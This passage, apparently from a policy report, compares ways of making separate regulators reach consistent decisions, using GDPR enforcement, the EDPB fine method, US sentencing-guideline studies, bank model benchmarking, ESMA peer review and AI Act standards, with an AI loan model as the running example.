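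Companies can also consider enforcement when they choose a location. Ireland attracted American technology companies partly with low taxes, so the number of headquarters there doesn't prove that they wanted a lenient regulator. But once they are there, Ireland's appointments affect enforcement in other countries too. In September 2025 Ireland appointed a data protection commissioner who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, and noyb criticised the choice. Working in an industry may help a regulator understand it, but people in the other countries had no vote on whether that benefit was worth the risk.

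A single decision can also spread a mistake. Suppose 27 authorities each have an 80% chance of judging an AI model correctly. If they decide independently, about 22 will be right on average. If one of them decides for all 27, the average is the same, but there is a 20% chance that every country gets the wrong answer.

A vote can reduce the risk of a wrong decision. If five people each have an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority will be right about 94% of the time. The EDPB has more than five members, but they work from the same file, so their judgments are not fully independent. If the lead authority never tested whether a lending model disadvantages women, more votes will not supply the missing evidence.

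Luxembourg's case against Amazon shows how one authority's error can affect all the others. Luxembourg's regulator, as lead authority, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its targeted advertising. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, a Luxembourg court largely accepted in March 2026 that Amazon had broken the law but annulled the fine because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. No other authority had a separate fine in place, because the one-stop-shop had given the case to Luxembourg.

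### The case for local enforcement

National authorities can act before a central procedure has properly begun. Italy stopped ChatGPT's use of Italian data ten days after the breach and obtained changes within weeks. Austria's dispute with Belgium over a cookie banner took eight months to resolve, and about six of those passed before the board had a complete file. The comparison favors Italy, since a temporary order needs less evidence than a final decision. But a quick temporary order may do more for someone whose data a system is exposing than a consistent ruling five years later.

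Local regulators may also know things that a central one does not. Banks' models lost information under ECB supervision, which suggests that standardisation can discard useful knowledge about borrowers. An authority in Vienna can read an Austrian applicant's refusal letter in German and knows which local records a credit agency is likely to hold. Such knowledge helps less in regulating a general-purpose model that works in much the same way everywhere.

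With several enforcers, more than one authority can also review a case. If only Belgium had had a say, the VRT complaint would have ended without anyone examining the banner, but the Austrian authority's objection kept it open. Early disagreement can expose a weak interpretation before it binds all of Europe, as it did when other authorities challenged Ireland's draft on Meta's advertising.

These arguments support giving local authorities a role more than they support giving each a separate final decision. Austria could challenge Belgium's draft without taking over the case, and a board could then settle the disagreement for both. Separate action is most useful when the lead authority does nothing. The 2027 rules let another authority act after the lead misses a deadline, but only on its own territory and for a limited time.

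## Helping separate regulators reach the same decision

Britain has no board that could settle a dispute between the ICO and the FCA, and the EDPB votes on fewer than 1% of cross-border cases. Most regulators will keep making their own decisions, so any agreement between them has to come from their working practices. Officials call efforts to bring about such agreement supervisory convergence, and researchers have measured the effect of only a few.

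### A shared method for setting fines

Authorities enforcing the GDPR differ most in the amounts they fine, according to National Law Review's *Thought Top 250 GDPR Fines Were High*. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) set out a common five-step method. They also apply to domestic cases, which the one-stop-shop does not cover.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a social media company with an annual turnover of €200 million sold its users' sensitive data to data brokers. The table follows that example up to the €4 million figure. The 30% increase after that comes from a different example, in which a sports club had broken the law in a similar way two years earlier.

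| Step | What the authority does | Worked fine | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts the breaches | One | Whether linked acts are one breach or several |
| 2a | Looks up the legal maximum | €20 million | Almost nothing |
| 2b | Grades the seriousness and picks a share of the maximum | High, 50%, so €10 million | The grade, then any share from 20% to 100% |
| 2c | Adjusts for turnover | 40% of that, so €4 million | Any share from 15% to 50%, or no adjustment |
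| 3 | Allows for the company's past and present behaviour | Up 30%, to €5.2 million | Which factors count, and how much |
| 4 | Checks the legal maximum | Below €20 million | Little in this case, but for larger groups, whose turnover counts |
| 5 | Asks whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive | No change | Whether to raise or lower it again |

Another authority could follow the same steps and reach a very different figure. If it also graded the breach as highly serious, its amount after step 2 could be anywhere from €600,000 to €10 million, which is almost 17 times the lowest figure. If it graded the breach as medium, the amount could be as low as €300,000. Steps 3 and 5 could widen the gap further, since the EDPB sets no percentages for them and warns that the increases in its examples are not precedents.

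In its guidelines on fines, the EDPB seeks "harmonisation on the starting points and methodology used to calculate a fine" but leaves the outcome to each authority. This shared method still settles some disagreements. In the WhatsApp case, for example, the Irish authority considered turnover relevant only to the legal maximum, a position that the guidelines rule out.

No published study shows whether fines have moved closer together since 2023. This is hard to check because the guidelines don't require an authority to state its exact starting amount or how much each factor added. If authorities published the figure they chose at each step, a researcher could see whether two fines differ because of the seriousness of the infringement, the company's turnover or something else.

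### What sentencing guidelines did to American judges

American criminal courts have tested a shared method much more thoroughly. In the 1980s, Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines for federal judges, and the guidelines took effect in November 1987. They contain a grid of 258 boxes. The judge scores the crime and the defendant's criminal record, and the box where the two scores meet gives a range of sentences. The top of each range is only about 25% above the bottom. Judges could sentence outside the range only in limited circumstances, and appeals courts checked their reasons.

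Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so researchers can attribute a lasting gap in average sentences to the judges.

| Period | Status of the guidelines | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Not yet in force | Expected gap between two judges | 17%, or 4.9 months |
| 1988–93 | Binding | Expected gap between two judges | 11%, or 3.9 months |
| 2000 to early 2005 | Binding | Extra time from a judge one standard deviation harsher than average | 2.6 months |
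| December 2007 to 2009 | Advisory | Extra time from a judge one standard deviation harsher than average | 5.3 months |

The first two rows come from *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999). The gap between judges fell by about a third as a percentage of sentence length but by only a fifth in months, because sentences became longer. Anderson and colleagues compared the same judges before and after the change, so new appointments cannot explain the fall. But Congress was introducing mandatory minimum sentences at around the same time, and these may account for part of it. The study also leaves out parole, which may have evened out some of the earlier differences in the time prisoners actually served.

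The guidelines became advisory in 2005, when the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the binding version violated the right to a jury trial. In December 2007, two more rulings required appeal courts to defer to judges who sentenced outside the recommended range, and allowed judges to leave the range because they disagreed with the commission's policy. Yang (2013) found in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* that the gap between judges then doubled, based on the last two periods in the table.

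The two studies use different measures, but one can be roughly converted to the other. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, the average gap between two randomly chosen judges is 2/√π, or about 1.13, standard deviations. Yang's figures then become average gaps of 2.9 months under binding guidelines and 6.0 months under advisory ones. The 6.0-month gap is larger than the 4.9-month gap from before the guidelines existed, but the studies covered different courts and cases, so this is weak evidence that judges differed more under advisory guidelines than under none.

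Even binding guidelines reduced the differences between judges only modestly. *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) estimated that the identity of the judge explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% ten years later. Both percentages are small because sentences vary far more with the crime than with the judge.

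The recommended ranges stayed in place after 2005, but the rules changed on whether judges had to follow them and how closely appeal courts would review their decisions. A shared method therefore seems to need some review of how it is applied. The EDPB's method resembles the later American system more than the earlier one, since its ranges are wide and the board can correct a fine only if the case crosses a border and another authority objects.

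Habit also kept some judges close to the guidelines. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, reports that judges appointed after *Booker* were less anchored to the guidelines than colleagues who had worked when the guidelines were binding. If a regulator relies on habit, the effect will probably fade as its staff change.

Some of the discretion had moved to the prosecutors. According to Yang, they appear to decide whether to bring charges with mandatory minimums based on which judge has the case. Data protection authorities could do something similar if the EDPB narrowed its fine ranges. An authority that thought the resulting fine was too high could classify a serious breach as medium, or issue a reprimand instead.

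### Judging the same test case

Bank supervisors can expose disagreement before it affects a real decision by having every bank run the same hypothetical portfolio through its own model. When two large banks use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, the one that reports lower risk may have safer borrowers or a more optimistic model. If both banks assess the same list of borrowers or trades, any difference in the results must come from the models.

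The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, published such a comparison in 2013. It asked 32 large banks how risky it was to lend to the same governments, banks and companies. The lenders largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but some put the risk consistently higher than others. For a few lenders, the differences were large enough to move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points.

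The differences between banks' estimates remained after they were exposed. In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how banks could use their own models and set a minimum for the results. EU supervisors still compare banks' estimates every year. When a bank's estimates differ sharply from those of its peers, its supervisor has to find out why.

Anderson and colleagues describe a similar exercise from 1974, in which fifty American federal judges received identical case files by post and proposed a sentence for each. In one case, the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years. Later researchers found that much of the apparent disagreement came from different assumptions about when the prisoner would be released on parole. The judges also didn't meet the defendants or hear from lawyers, and may have taken less care than they would have in court.

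To run the exercise with an AI system, ten regulators could each receive the same twelve files about the bank's loan model. Each file would contain the refusal letter, the technical documentation, and approval and repayment figures for each group. Some files would differ in only one fact, such as whether the loan officer spends 20 seconds or ten minutes on each refusal. Without seeing the others' answers, each regulator would record whether it would open a case, whether it finds a breach, and what remedy or fine it would choose. The organisers would then compare the answers, and the regulators would discuss the files they disagreed on most.

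Ideally, two teams at each regulator would assess the files separately. If teams from the same regulator disagreed about breach in 15% of files, and teams from different regulators in 40%, most of the disagreement would come from differences between regulators, and a common handbook or a court ruling might help. If both figures were around 40%, each regulator would do better to start with its own training. With three people per team and half a day per file, the exercise would take 360 working days in total, or 36 per regulator.

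The case files would have to state what follows from each remedy, so that the regulators did not make different assumptions, as the judges did about parole. They would also need to include the reasoning each regulator's statute requires, or the organisers could mistake justified differences for inconsistency. But case files cannot test whether a regulator would have found the evidence by itself, and finding evidence was the main weakness of New York City's checks on hiring tools.

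### Peer review and joint inspections

Peer review can reach that earlier stage because reviewers look at how a regulator chooses its cases and gathers evidence. In the EU, an investment firm licensed in one country may serve customers in all the others, and its home authority supervises most of what it does there. A weak authority in Cyprus can therefore leave savers in Germany or Italy unprotected. ESMA's *Peer review on supervision of cross-border activities of investment firms* (2022) examined six home authorities through questionnaires, samples of their files and remote visits.

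ESMA found that most of the six did not know enough about what their firms did abroad. Cyprus was the most serious case. Its authority supervised 239 investment firms in 2020 with 13 staff for ongoing supervision and investigations, and ESMA described its interventions as "too little and/or too late". A firm with serious or repeated breaches might be suspended for a few weeks. ESMA recommended that all six ask firms about their foreign plans before licensing them, collect data regularly, and use it to decide which firms to inspect. It also told Cyprus to hire significantly more supervisors and aim for lasting compliance instead of fixing one problem at a time.

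The follow-up came in July 2026, more than four years later. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes follow-up report to the peer review on the supervision* (2026) summarises what had changed.

| Authority | Change since 2022 | What ESMA still wants |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Closer checks before licensing, and much faster replies to other authorities | More attention to a firm's history when choosing sanctions |
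| Germany | More structured checks before licensing | More proactive examinations of high-risk firms |
| Netherlands | More information about firms' activities abroad | Written criteria for licensing, in place of case-by-case judgement |
| Malta | More staff | Nothing specific, since the feared effects of rapid growth did not appear |

ESMA (2026) concludes that the review had "successfully driven improvements", but it was assessing its own programme and had no comparison group. Authorities that it did not review may have improved as well. The changes are mostly procedural, and no one has tested whether the Cypriot and German authorities would now treat the same firm alike. Still, the review led to specific changes in how authorities decide whether to act at all, which is probably where regulators differ most.

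There is better evidence for joint inspections. In the King County trial, the health department randomly assigned about half of its food inspectors to the paired visits. Daniel Ho, who ran the trial, found that these inspectors began to cite more violations and differ less from one another, relative to colleagues who worked as usual. They also discussed their disagreements and helped write guidance on the points that caused them, so the visits alone may not explain the whole effect. The inspectors worked for one department under one code, whereas an ICO official and an FCA official who visited the bank together and examined the same model would still apply different statutes.

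### Forums and joint guidance

The DRCF, which the British regulators set up in 2020, is the obvious body to organise such visits. So far it has mostly published joint research and explanations of how its members understand words like transparency and fairness. In April 2024 it also opened a one-year pilot of an advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, for companies whose questions fell within the remits of at least two members. A lender could send one question and get one co-ordinated reply instead of writing to the ICO and the FCA separately.

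The replies were informal and did not bind any of the regulators, and the forum cannot make its members agree. The EHRC and the Financial Ombudsman Service, both of which could judge the loan applicant's case, are not members. The DRCF can therefore help a company learn that two regulators interpret fairness differently, but the company has to satisfy both if neither changes its interpretation.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers to potentially serious harm through a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do. This guidance would help banks, but if the FCA wrote it alone, its interpretation could move further from the ICO's. To reduce the divergence, the FCA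 would need to draft the parts on explanations and fairness with the ICO.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found in its 2023 report on British AI regulation that an uneven network of regulators oversees education and policing, and that no regulator comprehensively monitors recruitment. A forum of existing regulators cannot produce consistent decisions about hiring tools if none of its members is responsible for hiring.

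Forums seem to work best when a court has already answered the main question, as one had for the task force on the 101 complaints. The evidence on whether discussion alone makes decision-makers more consistent is mixed. Australian nursing-home inspectors agreed slightly more after conferring. But in the 1974 exercise, judges from a court where colleagues routinely conferred before sentencing were no more consistent than the others.

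### Technical standards

A technical standard turns a broad requirement into a check that different people can repeat. For example, European law requires toys to be safe, and the toy standard specifies how hard and how long a laboratory should pull on a teddy bear's eyes to see whether they come off. Two laboratories that follow it should get the same result.

The AI Act relies on the same approach. If a supplier follows an approved standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first public consultation on a draft standard, for quality management, began in October 2025. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which will now apply from December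 2027. The presumption applies only once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, authorities have to interpret the Act's general wording themselves.

Fairness will be harder to standardise than teddy bears' eyes. A standard can require the bank to measure error rates for men and women, and can specify which data to use and how to record the results. Two authorities would at least be looking at the same numbers. But somebody still has to decide whether to compare error rates or approval rates, and how large a gap is acceptable. If the standard leaves those decisions to the supplier, as the ICO's guidance does, the authorities may agree that the bank followed the standard but disagree about whether its model is fair. If the decisions are written into the standard, engineers and company representatives on a technical committee will have made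 them because legislators did not.

The presumption also covers only the AI Act, so a supplier could follow every standard and still lose a case under the GDPR or discrimination law.

### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the mechanisms by how well researchers have shown that they bring decisions closer together.

| Rank | Mechanism | Stage it aligns | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow ranges that an appeal court enforces | Size of the penalty | Sentencing gaps fell under binding guidelines and doubled after they became advisory |
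| 2 | Joint inspections | Finding a breach | A randomised trial in one health department |
| 3 | Shared test cases | Meaning of the principle, breach and penalty | Bank exercises that exposed differences but did not remove them |
| 4 | Peer review of whole authorities | Whether to act | ESMA's follow-up, with no comparison group |
| 5 | Forums and joint guidance | Meaning of the principle | The task force on the 101 complaints |
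| 6 | Technical standards | Finding a breach | Product safety, with no results yet for AI |

The two best-supported mechanisms were tested on people working in one system under one law, so their effect on separate regulators could be smaller. The EDPB's fining method ranks well below the American guidelines because its ranges are much wider. A low rank means the evidence is thin, and standards may prove more effective than joint inspections once someone measures their effect.

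Test cases look like the best place for Britain to start. They need no legislation, they work across different statutes, and they would show which of the other mechanisms are worth paying for.

### The risk of being consistently wrong

A uniform method, like a single decision-maker, can spread one mistake to every regulator. Suppose the right fine for a breach is €4 million, and three authorities impose €2 million, €4 million and €6 million. Statisticians often measure error by squaring each miss, which gives large mistakes more weight. The average squared error here is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. If a common method makes all three impose €5 million, the average falls to 1. If it makes them all impose €7 million, the average rises to 9. The method reduces this error only if the fine it produces is within about €1.6 million of the right one (√2.7 ≈ 1.6).

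American federal law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and the sentencing guidelines used the same ratio. Judges could apply it with perfect consistency and still pass sentences that many of them considered unjust. Anderson and colleagues explicitly leave such differences out of their measure, so the fall from 17% to 11% does not show that sentences became fairer.

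A 2007 Supreme Court ruling let judges reject that ratio, and some did while others kept to it. Part of the disparity Yang measured may therefore come from judges correcting a bad rule at different speeds. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010. In a survey that year, which Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the binding one. The judges had a stake in their own discretion, but Kate Stith, who had helped measure the earlier fall in disparity, also defended the advisory system in a 2012 article with Baron-Evans, a lawyer for the federal public defenders.

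The objection is strongest against methods that nobody can question or revise. A regulator can keep a common starting point and still let officials depart from it if they record why. If officials at several regulators keep departing in the same direction, the method is probably wrong and its designers should change it. Evidence from bank supervision supports this kind of compromise, since fixed weights predicted problem loans slightly better when examiners still graded each component themselves.

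EU law on the hypothetical portfolios similarly forbids a supervisor that corrects an outlying bank from pushing all banks towards one preferred method or encouraging herd behaviour, because the outlier may be the only bank that has noticed a risk. Likewise, if nine regulators clear the loan model and the tenth finds that it misreads self-employed people's incomes, the nine should check the tenth's evidence before asking it to change its decision.
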